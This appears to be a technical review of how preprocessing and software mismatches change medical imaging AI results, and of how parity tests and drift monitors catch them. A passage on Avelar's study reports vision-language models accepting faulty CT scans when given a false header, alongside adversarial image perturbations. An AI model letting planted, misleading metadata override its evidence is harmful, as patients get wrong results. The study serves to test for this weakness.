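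Biondo, Bennallick and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-age in ultra-low-field MRI*, analysed existing scans of 23 healthy adults, taken on an ordinary 3-tesla scanner and two portable ones with a much weaker magnetic field. One of their models, PyBrainAge, estimates age from FreeSurfer measurements. They tested it with FreeSurfer versions 7.4.0 and 8.0.0 (a beta release) and two of the software's commands. The standard command, recon-all, works best on high-resolution research scans, while recon-all-clinical uses neural networks designed for scans of varying quality.

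The table shows R², with the mean absolute error in years in brackets. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving everyone the group's average age.

| Command and scanner | Version 7.4.0 | Version 8.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| recon-all, portable scanner 1 | −0.01 (12.40) | 0.29 (10.11) |
| recon-all, portable scanner 2 | −0.17 (13.20) | 0.29 (9.47) |
| recon-all, 3 tesla | 0.65 (7.05) | 0.36 (9.79) |
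| recon-all-clinical, portable scanner 1 | 0.56 (7.99) | 0.54 (8.25) |
| recon-all-clinical, portable scanner 2 | 0.42 (9.12) | 0.41 (9.43) |
| recon-all-clinical, 3 tesla | 0.32 (9.40) | 0.32 (9.47) |

With recon-all, the update improved the estimates from the portable scanners but worsened those from the ordinary scanner. With recon-all-clinical, it made almost no difference. A hospital that tested the update only on portable scans, or only with recon-all-clinical, would have missed the decline in estimates from its ordinary scanner.

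A version mismatch could explain the loss of accuracy at 3 tesla, because PyBrainAge is designed for measurements like those from version 7. The correlation between estimated and real age fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, so the model still ranked people by age almost as well, and most of the added error was in the size of the estimates. On the portable scans, better measurements from the new version may have outweighed the mismatch. The exact figures are uncertain because the results come from few people and one scan from each portable scanner failed the quality check under version 8.0.0.

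### One processor or several

Hospitals may run large models on several graphics processors to save time or memory. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can affect the result because computers round as they go. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Real calculations keep more digits, but a network performs millions of additions, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly equal answers the model gives.

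*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* measured how often a medical language model, HuatuoGPT2-7B, gave different outputs to the same questions when run on an ordinary setup and on two processors using DeepSpeed, a program that divides the work between them. The outputs differed for 24.85% of 14,369 questions in one English set, 25.80% in a Chinese set and 45.82% in a third set.

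These questions contained only text. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word influences the ones after it, so a different choice between two nearly tied words can change the rest of the answer. An image classifier produces only one result per scan, so its output would probably change less often.

The paper also reports a deliberate search for a slight change to each image that would make the model give the right answer on one processor and a wrong one on several others. The search succeeded for 21% to 43% of images with image-only models, and for 32% to 98% with models that combine images and text. Many images are therefore close to ones that would cause a disagreement, but these rates don't measure how often processors would give different answers for unaltered scans. When the researchers ran the most sensitive parts of each network at higher precision, the average success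 rate fell from 56% to 21%.

The paper doesn't report whether accuracy changed. The text comparison counted differences without checking which answer was right, and the image search looked only for cases where the distributed version was wrong.

### Average accuracy and individual patients

Accuracy can stay almost the same while many patients' results change. Suppose an update makes 50 correct results wrong and 40 wrong results correct among 1,000 patients. Accuracy falls by only 1 percentage point, but 90 patients get a different result. In general, if b results become wrong and c become right among N patients, accuracy changes by (c − b)/N, but at least (b + c)/N of the patients get a different result. *SysNoise* reports only the change in accuracy, so where it reports a loss of about 1 point, many more than 1% of predictions may have changed.

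Gronenschild and colleagues compared volumes measured with version 4.3.1 on the Mac and the Hewlett-Packard workstation. The average difference was only 0.13% when increases and decreases could cancel out, and no structure's volume differed significantly. Ignoring the direction of the change, the average difference was 4.28%. These errors might have little effect on a study comparing large groups, since they mostly cancel out, but they can't cancel out in a single patient's measurement.

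The risk is greatest when doctors compare a patient's new scan with an old one. Gronenschild and colleagues cite whole-brain volumes 4% to 11% smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease than in healthy people. The switch to FreeSurfer 5.0.0 changed measured whole-brain volume by 4.8%. If a hospital updated the program between two visits, the update alone could make the patient's brain appear to shrink or grow by that much. The researchers recommend reprocessing the earlier scans with the new version.

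## Which real failures have been traced to preprocessing?

To show that preprocessing caused a failure, investigators have to find the step that differs and measure how the output changes when they correct it. Few published cases meet both conditions. The clearest come from research rather than routine care, and include the fetal ultrasound study of squeezed images and Jena and colleagues' test of padded brain scans. In other cases, investigators found a fault but didn't measure its effect, or measured a change in output without finding the cause.

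### A mammography upgrade that tripled the recall rate

The best-measured case involving hospital equipment comes from breast screening. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, studied a commercial AI product that decides which women to recall for further tests. After a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, the product's recall rate rose about threefold. The researchers corrected this with a separate decision threshold for each software version. With those thresholds, the product would have recalled 277 of 303 women whose cancer was found at screening (91.4%) and 47 of 138 whose cancer appeared between screenings (34.1%).

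Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) appear to describe the same study in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, but they put the increase at about fourfold. They write that the upgrade changed image sharpness but was "hardly visible to the human eye".

The upgrade changed the stored file, so this was not strictly a preprocessing mismatch. Mammography machines reduce noise, sharpen edges and adjust contrast before they store the image that most AI products use. The product's own pipeline could have stayed the same, in which case a parity test would have found nothing wrong. Measuring the upgrade's effect directly would require processing the same raw data with both software versions, but hospitals rarely keep raw mammograms for long. The comparison therefore used images taken before and after the upgrade, although a change in the patients is unlikely to have tripled the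 recall rate.

The study that Mackenzie and colleagues describe was retrospective, so the product would have read old images and its recalls would have affected nobody. Later accounts make the case sound more dramatic. For example, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) presents it as a problem that a clinical team noticed after installing the product, which then flagged nearly 50% of studies.

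The upgrade may not fully explain the recall rate of nearly 50% either. The accepted manuscript of *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* lists the threefold increase separately from the fall in recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0% after recalibration. Some of the excess recalls could have come from a threshold that was already unsuitable for the site before the upgrade.

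Mackenzie and colleagues also investigated how much image processing varies in practice, using header data from 498 UK mammography systems of seven models. Each model had between 2 and 7 versions of the workstation software and between 3 and 10 image-processing versions or settings. The 43 machines of one Siemens model used ten image-processing versions or settings, including one apparently made for a single screening centre. The Hologic machines that one medical physics department tested were running between two and six software versions at any one time. The audit shows how often the conditions for such a failure exist, but it can't show how often one occurs because it didn't test any AI products.

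### Inverted radiographs in a benchmark

In another case, an audit found the faulty step but not the size of its effect. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) re-examined a pilot study by the same author. The pilot had compared five families of vision-language models, which wrote reports on 30 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection. Each model was to use two prompts, giving 300 reports in total.

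Four of the 30 studies were stored as MONOCHROME1. The software applied a window and saved each image as an 8-bit JPEG, but it didn't invert these four, so the models received them as negatives. Each of the five models was to report on every study with two prompts, so the error affected 40 of the 300 planned reports.

The same four files also had no record of the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They may have come from similar equipment, but Kozłowski did not investigate this. Comparing the models' scores on these four images with those on the other 26 would therefore be a poor way to measure the effect of inversion, because the two groups could differ in other ways.

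A better test would give the models the same four images with and without the inversion. Kozłowski didn't do this or estimate how the inversion had changed the reports. The original experiment would also be hard to repeat exactly, because the project didn't record which model versions the companies' servers actually used.

The existing results can't settle the matter either, because the audit found many other faults:

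- A programming error gave all 60 reports from Claude the same third prompt, although their labels said that half used one prompt and half another.
- Two output files were empty and one was missing, but the log recorded the empty files as successful.
- The software that converted the reports into labels read only the first 4,000 characters of five reports, and nobody had checked its labels against human readings.
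- The analysis removed missing results from each column separately and then matched the remaining results by position. After the first gap, it could compare different patients or findings.

A review before submission at first seemed to require only numerical corrections. Correcting the matching error raised the number of statistically significant comparisons from 18 to 20 out of 45. Kozłowski still withdrew all claims about the models' performance and the effect of the prompts, because the correction did not fix the missing prompts or the wrong images.

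The audit covers one small project, and its author also designed the original study. No independent group has repeated it. Kozłowski checked the polarity but not the rest of the rendering process, including the window choice, lookup tables and compression, so there could be other preprocessing errors. The misleading pixel values in the 2019 haemorrhage contest are a similar case, with a known fault but no measured effect.

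### Recalls of image-processing software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes recalls of medical software, including programs that process images with fixed formulas. In four recent recalls, software misprocessed valid scans. These were not failures of AI models, but they involved the same kind of fault. The companies sent out warnings and instructions rather than removing the products.

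Two of the recalls concern the standardised uptake value (SUV) in PET scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The usual formula is

SUV = C × W / D

where C is the concentration of tracer in the tissue, W is the patient's weight and D is the injected dose, reduced to allow for radioactive decay before the scan. Doctors use the SUV to judge how active a tumour is and whether treatment is working.

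FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall IntelePACS Image fusion module* (2025) describes an Intelerad viewer that miscalculated the SUV only on days when the clocks changed for daylight saving. The company told users to check the elapsed time between injection and scan, which suggests that the software got this wrong. Fluorine-18, the most common radioactive label for PET, loses half its activity in about 110 minutes, so a one-hour error would make the SUV 46% too high or nearly a third too low. A tumour with a true SUV of 4.0 would then read 5.8 or 2.7, both believable values.

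The recall covered 88 units, and Intelerad asked customers to check for affected scans going back to 2022. Testing would have missed the fault on almost every day of the year.

The other SUV error depended on which images the user combined. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MIM* (2025), MIM's software could report a maximum SUV that was too high after overlaying two images with different fields of view. The recall covered 352 units. The default workflows never combined such images and gave correct values. Resampling may explain the error, because overlaying images usually requires resampling one of them, and some interpolation methods can overshoot the original values. The recall notice does not identify the faulty step.

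The largest of these recalls involved 2,439 systems running Philips Vue PACS, a program for storing and viewing scans. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Philips* (2024) reports that the program could produce incorrect maps of ischaemia (poor blood supply) from CT scans that track contrast agent through the brain. Doctors use such maps when deciding how to treat a stroke.

Philips' *URGENT Field Safety Notice* (2024) explains that the error affected only scans from Siemens machines. The first calculation was correct, but if the user exported the maps, reopened the study and recalculated them, the new maps and measurements could be wrong. The same scan could therefore give two different results in the same program, which makes this the recall most like a preprocessing mismatch. A warning appeared when the user reopened the study, so the failure was not completely silent. Philips had received no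 reports of harm by September 2024.

The fourth recall, in March 2026, was of software from EchoPixel. The FDA warns that the software could show a scan in the wrong orientation, including with left and right swapped. The problem involved Enhanced Multi-frame DICOM, the same many-slice format in which programs can miss the slope and intercept.

All four programs worked correctly in many situations and failed only with a particular date, combination of images, sequence of actions or file format. Preprocessing code for an AI model could have similar faults, and they would be harder to spot because nobody can work out by hand what probability a neural network should have given. In contrast, a user can recalculate an SUV from the injection time, dose and weight, which is almost exactly what Intelerad's temporary workaround involved.

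### Updates that changed results for unknown reasons

Some hospitals have measured large changes after updating an AI product but have not established which part of the software caused them. Carey's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* reports one such case from the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center uses an AI product to estimate calcium in the heart's arteries from chest CT scans. Researchers there ran 110 patients' scans through versions 1.3 and 1.4.

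In patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 with the old version to 288.5 with the new one, a drop of 36%. Eighteen patients moved from the moderate category to the minimal one, and another moved from severe to minimal. Such changes could affect decisions about preventive treatment. The new version did detect eight of the ten stents in the group, whereas the old one had detected none.

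Because both versions analysed the same scans, differences between patients or scanners can't explain the change. The vendor had added training data and model parameters and changed how the software outlined calcium. There is no report of a preprocessing change, so the model is the more likely cause.

A preprocessing change could still produce a similar result. The traditional Agatston score multiplies the area of each calcified spot by a weight that depends on its brightest point. The weight is 1 for a peak of 130 to 199 HU and 2 for 200 to 299 HU. If smoother interpolation lowered the peak from 210 to 190 HU, the spot would contribute half as much to the score, even if its area stayed the same. The vendor could separate the two causes by running the old model with the new pipeline and the new model with the old pipeline.

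It's also unclear which version was more accurate. The researchers said that version 1.4 underestimated calcium, but they were comparing it with version 1.3. Radiologists preferred the older version in most cases, though this was a subjective judgement. The vendor had made the update under a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA agrees to certain changes in advance. When the problem emerged, the hospital could not simply switch back and had to discuss its options with the vendor.

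The Royal College of Radiologists describes a similar problem with software that measures lung nodules on CT. After an update, the old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the size measurements differed enough to change the recommended follow-up. The college doesn't name the product, give the number of scans or identify the component responsible. It says that both versions analysed the same scans, but its chart titles refer to a "primary" and a "secondary" scan, which leaves some doubt about what the audit compared.

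*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a live trial of Google's breast screening system on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, in which the system did not influence care. The new data differed systematically from the earlier data (a distribution shift), and the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. Image processing is a plausible cause because it varies so much between UK mammography systems, but differences in the patients or the machines could have the same effect.

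### Did a hospital really pause its triage AI?

*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, *RadioGraphics*, 2026) gives the example of a triage system, which moves urgent scans up the reading list. A graph tracks over ten weeks how far the system's predictions for scans from one scanner had moved from their original distribution. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they move apart.

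The caption describes a software update in week 6, after which the divergence crossed the alarm threshold in week 7. An investigation followed, and staff partly returned to the old software in week 8. They paused the triage system while they fixed errors in preprocessing, then retested it and put it back into use. By week 10, the divergence had returned to normal.

This episode may well be an illustration rather than a real event. The article is an educational guide to a proposed monitoring system, and its other graphic is explicitly conceptual. The caption does not indicate whether the data are real, and it includes no hospital, scanner or product name and no number of patients. If the episode did happen in a hospital, it would be the most direct public example of a preprocessing fault interrupting the clinical use of AI.

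There is some reason to think the episode could be real. Co-author Charlene Liew presented work in 2024 on using changes over time to monitor a chest X-ray model in a real clinical setting, and Venugopal and colleagues cite that work. The group therefore had access to relevant data, but the graph may not have used them, so the episode can't count as a documented failure without further confirmation.

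Even if the data are real, the graph would show only that the system's predictions changed and then recovered. It doesn't show how many urgent scans the system missed or how many patients waited longer for a diagnosis.

### Why the public record is thin

A preprocessing fault can cause many wrong results, none of which anyone would report on its own. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a brain bleed, and a preprocessing mismatch lowers a model's detection rate from 90% to 80%. The number of missed bleeds rises from 5 to 10. Doctors already know that the model misses some bleeds, so each of the ten looks like an ordinary error, and the fault becomes visible only when someone counts them.

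US rules require manufacturers to report individual deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that reporting individual events doesn't suit predictions expressed as probabilities. If a model gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, that may not be a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, its probabilities are too high, but no individual report would reveal it.

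Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's database of such events for 823 AI devices that the agency had cleared, and found 943 reports. Most of the reports concerned either a system for identifying microbes or a blood glucose monitor. Only 11 were in the category for radiological image processing, which also covers the recalled MIM, Intelerad and Philips products. The low count could mean that few faults occurred or that few people reported them, and the database doesn't show how often each device was used.

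The reports came from a small number of products, though perhaps not as few as the paper claims. Its text attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product categories in its table account for only 776 reports, or 82%. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, so an investigator could not match the undated reports to a software update.

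People may also stop using a poor product without reporting it. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a triage tool that doctors find unhelpful and begin to ignore. A preprocessing mismatch could make a good model unhelpful in the same way, and the hospital might conclude that the model itself was poor.

Recall data have similar gaps. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024. For 22 of those 43, they found no earlier signs of trouble in the FDA's event reports or in safety notices from 18 European countries.

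Ren and colleagues sorted the problems into internationally agreed categories. Among recalled devices, the most common problems involved how people used the device (12 devices), its software (11) and its output (10). None of the categories they list is specific to preprocessing. A missing rescale intercept could count as a software problem, an output problem or an incompatibility between two products, depending on who wrote the report and how much they knew. Nine recalled devices had reports with too little information to identify the problem.

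Another study, described in Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*, linked 182 recalls to 60 of 950 AI devices. Its recall categories included diagnostic or measurement errors, loss or delay of function, and physical hazards. These describe effects rather than causes, so a wrong measurement would fall into the same category whether it came from poor training data or incorrect voxel spacing.

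The FDA records a cause for each recall, but usually in only a few words. It lists the cause of the MIM, Intelerad, Philips and EchoPixel recalls as "software design". Only the longer descriptions show that one error involved the clock and another the orientation of the image. A researcher looking for preprocessing faults would have to read the descriptions one by one, and even then might not learn which step was faulty.

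In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to report incidents to the medicines and devices regulator themselves, whether or not the vendor is involved. Since October 2024, hospitals have also had to keep a list of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year it was installed. The list could help link a change in results to an update of the AI product, but the required details for that product would not show an update to the mammography machine or archive that supplies its images.

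Research papers are also an incomplete record of failures. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, note that researchers and journals tend to favour successful results, so many failures are never published. Developers who find a preprocessing error before publication can fix it and report only the corrected score.

Stogiannos and colleagues group the published failures into problems with the model over its lifetime, problems with technical infrastructure, and human factors. Preprocessing mismatches can fall into more than one group, so two hospitals could classify the same fault differently. For example, a model may fail because its images have unfamiliar brightness or resolution, but the cause could be a software upgrade, an incompatible archive or an engineer's misunderstanding of the original code.

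## How can a mismatch be found and prevented?

A parity test sends the same files through the development and deployment pipelines and compares the preprocessed arrays and the model's outputs. The test doesn't require diagnoses, so a developer can run it before the product is used on any patient.

### Running a parity test

Files used to test for a mismatch should come from the hospital's archive, in the form the product will receive. Copies already converted to NIfTI or PNG skip the decoding steps, where many mismatches arise. Anonymisation software may also have removed header fields that the pipeline needs.

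Both pipelines process each file and save the array after every stage. Suppose the deployed software fails to find the rescale intercept in a many-slice CT file. The table traces one voxel of brain tissue, surrounded by similar voxels, through these stages.

| After this stage | Development | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 1064 | 1064 |
| Conversion to HU | 40 | 1064 |
| Resampling | 40 | 1064 |
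| Brain window | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The arrays first differ after the conversion to HU, so the fault is in that step. The tester should then feed the development pipeline's HU values into the deployed resampling step and continue from there. Otherwise this large error could hide a smaller one in a later step.

Comparing only the final arrays can miss a mismatch, because a later step can hide an earlier difference. For example, rescaling each image by its own minimum and maximum cancels out a High Bit error.

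Last, the tester should compare the model's outputs and count how many patients cross the decision threshold in each direction, because opposite changes cancel out in an average. If the arrays match but the outputs don't, the cause is in how the computer runs the network or handles its results.

*ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that makes this kind of comparison for phone apps. A developer adds a few lines of code to save the app's intermediate results, and the tool runs the same data through a trusted reference pipeline. It compares accuracy first, then the output of each network layer. Finally, it runs short checks for suspected causes. For example, if two colour images differ, one check swaps the red and blue channels in one of them. If the images then match, the app had the channels in the wrong order.

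The tool found preprocessing bugs and faulty operations inside networks, and fixing them improved accuracy by up to 30%. The systems it examined were not medical products, but the faults would be familiar in a hospital, including resizing images without smoothing and supplying values from 0 to 1 to a network that expected −1 to 1.

Finding such faults by hand can take weeks or months, according to Qiu and colleagues. *An Experience Report on Machine Learning Reproducibility* (2021) describes one example that took its team several months to debug, and recommends comparing the data pipeline's output with that of a reference implementation.

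A parity test can't show that either pipeline is correct, because the two will agree if they misread the same padding value in the same way. The test would also miss a change made before the file was stored, such as the mammography upgrade that tripled a product's recall rate.

Hospitals usually can't see the arrays inside a vendor's product, but they can compare outputs. The vendor could supply a set of files with the expected results, and the hospital could send the files through its own archive and network.

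### Setting tolerances

Each stage needs its own tolerance, because decoding a losslessly stored file gives whole numbers, which should match exactly, but resampling produces fractions, which two processors may round differently.

*SurvBench* (2025), a preprocessing pipeline for health records, has a test that checks whether its results on ordinary and graphics processors differ by no more than 0.00001. The developers may not publish a release until this test passes. The test is skipped on machines without the necessary graphics software, so the release checklist requires a pass on a machine that has it. An imaging team would need the same precaution, because a skipped test, like a passing one, produces no errors.

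The same tolerance on rescaled pixel values allows a different error in Hounsfield units (HU) depending on the window width. On a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.01 equals 0.8 HU in a brain window 80 HU wide and 28 HU in a bone window 2800 HU wide.

The tester should check the largest difference as well as the average. In a 96 × 96 × 96 array with 2 mm voxels, a round bleed 20 mm across fills about 520 of 884,736 voxels. If the deployed pipeline changed only those voxels, each by 0.5, the average difference over the whole array would be 0.0003.

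A developer can reasonably set the output tolerance by running the approved pipeline on every type of computer it supports and measuring how much the results vary. Any larger difference needs an explanation. The developer should also examine any change that moves a patient's result across the threshold, however small the numerical difference.

### How many files are enough?

If a fraction p of files would give different results, the chance of missing all of them in n random files is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper 95% limit on p after a test with no disagreements:

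p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 files, the limit is 0.99%. In a hospital that performs 50,000 scans a year, a fault at that rate would affect nearly 500 of them.

A random sample is also a poor way to find faults confined to a rare encoding. If 1 file in 1,000 uses that encoding, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The test would then pass, and about 50 patients a year could get a wrong result. A sample would need about 3,000 files to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

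A tester can save a lot of work by choosing some files by header type. A script can list the combinations of bit depth, sign, polarity, slope and intercept, compression, padding, voxel spacing and file format in the archive, along with the scanner's model and software version. The tester then takes several files of each kind, including the rarest.

Files with the same header type usually follow the same path through the code, so comparing even a few is informative, but it doesn't prove that the type is free of mismatches. Ten files without a disagreement still leave an upper limit of 26% on the disagreement rate for that type. Some faults also appear only at certain pixel values, as when a program reads unsigned 16-bit files as signed. Testers can use artificial files with known correct values to cover such cases, as well as encodings the archive doesn't yet contain.

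The random sample is still necessary because nobody can list every header property that might matter. It should include only scans from different patients, since 300 slices from ten patients provide much less evidence than 300 separate scans.

### What monitoring can and cannot show

Once a product is in use, hospitals can monitor its inputs and outputs for changes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a summary statistic over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. The hospital then has to investigate the cause.

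In 2024, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) described how the healthcare company Dasa monitors a model that removes noise from MRI scans. Dasa plots the mean, median and standard deviation of the voxel values that go into the model.

Such a chart can reveal a sudden change in most scans, but it may miss a fault in a few. If 1% of CT files lost an intercept of −1024, the overall mean would rise by only about 10 HU, which ordinary variation between patients could hide. Checking each file separately would catch the error easily, since every value in an affected scan would be about 1000 HU too high.

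Monitoring software has to measure the final array, just before it enters the network. If it charted the stored pixel values instead, the charts would not change when an update altered the resizing step.

A monitoring chart that uses the first month of deployment as its baseline will not detect a mismatch that was present from the start, because later months will look the same. Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reported a different warning sign, a large gap between test accuracy and live accuracy immediately after deployment. Hospitals may not see this gap for some time, because they need confirmed diagnoses to measure accuracy.

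Comparing the hospital's arrays with the developers' own can reveal a mismatch from the first day, but the hospital's patients and scanners probably differ too, so an alarm doesn't show the cause. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, the same test detected a change of X-ray manufacturer and a change in patients' ages, and responded more weakly to a change of department.

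A parity test on recent files can help identify the cause. If the two pipelines produce matching outputs, the cause probably lies in the patients, the scanners or something else upstream.

### How well do drift detectors work?

Researchers call such changes drift or distribution shift and have tested two main kinds of detector. Output monitors compare the model's recent predictions with earlier ones. Feature monitors use a neural network to summarise each image as a list of numbers and compare those lists.

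Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested an output monitor and several feature monitors on radiographs, mammograms and photographs of the retina. With 250 mammography exams, the output monitor detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while nearly all the feature monitors detected at least 80%. The output monitor was better at detecting changes in how common a disease was, of which the feature monitors detected fewer than half on average.

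A method that combined the two kinds detected more than 80% of nearly every type of change when 1,000 images were available. It could also distinguish a change in disease frequency from a change in the images, but it couldn't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients. A preprocessing fault would fall into the same broad category as a new scanner or a new group of patients.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to a preprocessing mismatch in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered the brightness, contrast, blur, resolution and other properties of chest radiographs in 30 ways and ran two existing classifiers on them. With 200 images in each comparison, a feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and an output monitor in 52%. The false alarm rate on unaltered images was between 3% and 7%.

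The feature monitor's alarms didn't necessarily mean that patients would get worse results. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the networks' internal features without changing any outputs. The feature monitor raised an alarm every time, and the output monitor never did.

The average change in predicted probability was a better guide to worsening of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. It estimated this worsening with less than half the error of a simple baseline, but its error for loss of AUC was 63% larger than the baseline's. Both classifiers had AUCs below the researchers' planned minimum of 0.75, but two other networks above that level showed a similar gap between the monitors.

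Output monitors did better in earlier studies. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest radiographs from a Canadian hospital group and found that an output monitor was nearly as sensitive as a combined one. Roschewitz and colleagues note that Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, found output monitors more accurate than one based on features. The best choice seems to depend on the type of change and on the network that summarises the images.

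Kore and colleagues also found that a model's average AUC stayed fairly stable when COVID-19 arrived, while the combined monitor detected the change after a delay. Detection depended on sample size. With 500 images, the monitor never detected an increase in the share of male patients, and with 4,000 it detected one only when the increase reached 40%. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 radiographs.

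*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated 60 days of monitoring at 100 images a day. The monitoring could detect changes such as children's radiographs appearing among adults' and a switch from one public dataset to another. These changes are much coarser than a change in interpolation method.

### Retraining can hide the cause

Some systems respond to a drop in accuracy by retraining the model. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) uses language-model agents to monitor 18 classifiers and retrain any whose score falls by more than 5% on at least one measure. It flagged eight, but for six of these the new data came from a random split of the original dataset, so there was no deliberate change to detect.

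The largest drop was in a CT classifier for COVID-19, where the share of one class it recognised fell from 92.2% to 17.5%. Retraining restored its performance, but the experiment did not test whether the two sets of images had been prepared differently.

If a preprocessing mismatch caused a drop in a model's scores in a hospital, retraining would adapt the model to the faulty images. The scores would recover, but a later correction to the pipeline would create a new mismatch. Running a parity test before retraining would be safer.

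### Vision-language models as input checkers

Developers could also ask a vision-language model to decide from the scan and its header whether the input is usable. Avelar (2026) found in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* that the decision can depend on whether the model receives the scan or the header first.

The experiment used 60 pairs of chest CT series. Avelar made three faulty versions of each pair by removing slices from the ends or the middle. The models had to reject any pair whose two series didn't cover the same part of the body or had slices missing. Avelar then gave the models a false header summary stating that the pair was complete.

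The table shows how often three models accepted a faulty pair that they had rejected when given only the image. Missing slices appeared as black areas in the aligned view, but in the native view the models had to detect them from the anatomy and position labels.

| Model and view | Image and false header together | False header after the model's answer | The same, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
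| Nemotron-3.5-VL, aligned | 43% | 100% | 1% |
| Nemotron-3.5-VL, native | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, aligned | 2% | 91% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, native | 35% | 99% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, aligned | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, native | 1% | 74% | 0% |

The models' answers generally matched whichever source came last. When the two Claude models received the false header first, adding the image corrected 98% to 100% of their wrong answers. Asking the models only to confirm their decision changed none of 1,072 correct rejections, so a second question alone doesn't explain the effect.

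The models were warned that the header might be wrong and that they should trust the image. This worked well for faulty pairs, but Haiku still rejected about 95% of good pairs when the header falsely described them as incomplete. The models also made mistakes when given only the aligned images, with Haiku rejecting 55% of the good pairs.

Each model saw only one slice plane per series, and the headers were one-line summaries. Even so, a simple program that compared the two images missed only one of 360 artificially faulty views and none of 48 views of real mismatches. Avelar used missing slices as a test case because the right answer is certain. The task does not need a language model, and ordinary code is more reliable for such checks and easier to test.

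If developers use a vision-language model, Avelar recommends testing it with the image alone, with a contradictory header alongside the image, and with that header given after the image. They should report missed faults and wrongly rejected scans separately.

### Preventing mismatches

The most direct way to prevent a mismatch is to ship the preprocessing code with the model, so that nobody has to rewrite it. Zinkevich's guide advises engineers to share code between training and live use wherever possible. The deployed code should also read its settings from the file the training program saved, because someone retyping a window level or voxel spacing can make a mistake.

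A container, which bundles a program with its libraries, can also keep software versions the same in development and deployment, but it doesn't control what happens to the file before it arrives or which processor runs the model. These are established engineering practices, but none of the imaging studies described here measured how many faults they prevent. Training on images processed with varied intensity windows or software versions can make the remaining differences less harmful.

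Kozłowski proposed stricter rules after finding the inverted radiographs in the benchmark audit. The software would record the preprocessing settings, the relevant DICOM fields, the software version and any inversion. It would reject an image if the polarity was unclear or, in a study limited to certain views, if the view was unknown. It would also store a hash of the final image, a short code calculated from the image's contents that would almost certainly change if even one pixel did.

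Hashes can confirm that every model in a comparison received the same image, or that a fixed set of test files still gives the same arrays after an update. They can't show whether an image is correct, because an inverted image has a valid hash too. They also allow no tolerance, so a harmless rounding difference looks the same as a serious error.

Most of this proposal is untested in practice. Kozłowski's code passes 36 tests, but they use artificial records and the project's own files, and only four cover the selection of patients and images. The code can check the recorded polarity and the format of a hash, but it doesn't re-render the image to verify the hash.

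*CT-PrepAgent* tests automatic refusal more fully. A language model chooses a scan series or a set of preparation settings from a fixed list, and ordinary code checks the choice, carries it out and verifies the result. If the software can't produce an acceptable file, it sets the case aside. The software also stops a repeat of a recorded run if the input or the plan has changed.

On 60 hospital CT studies, the system produced verified files for 42. It refused the other 18, which staff would have to handle some other way, although some may have been unusable. The system checked the position, orientation and voxel spacing of the finished files. The paper doesn't list a check of the Hounsfield unit (HU) values, so a missing rescale intercept might still go undetected.

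### What checklists and regulators ask for

Research checklists call for authors to describe their preprocessing. According to Kozłowski, the 2024 update of CLAIM, a widely used checklist for AI in medical imaging, covers both preprocessing and software. Kline, Kitamura and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers*, ask reviewers to check that authors name the main software versions and define and justify every step that changes the pixels.

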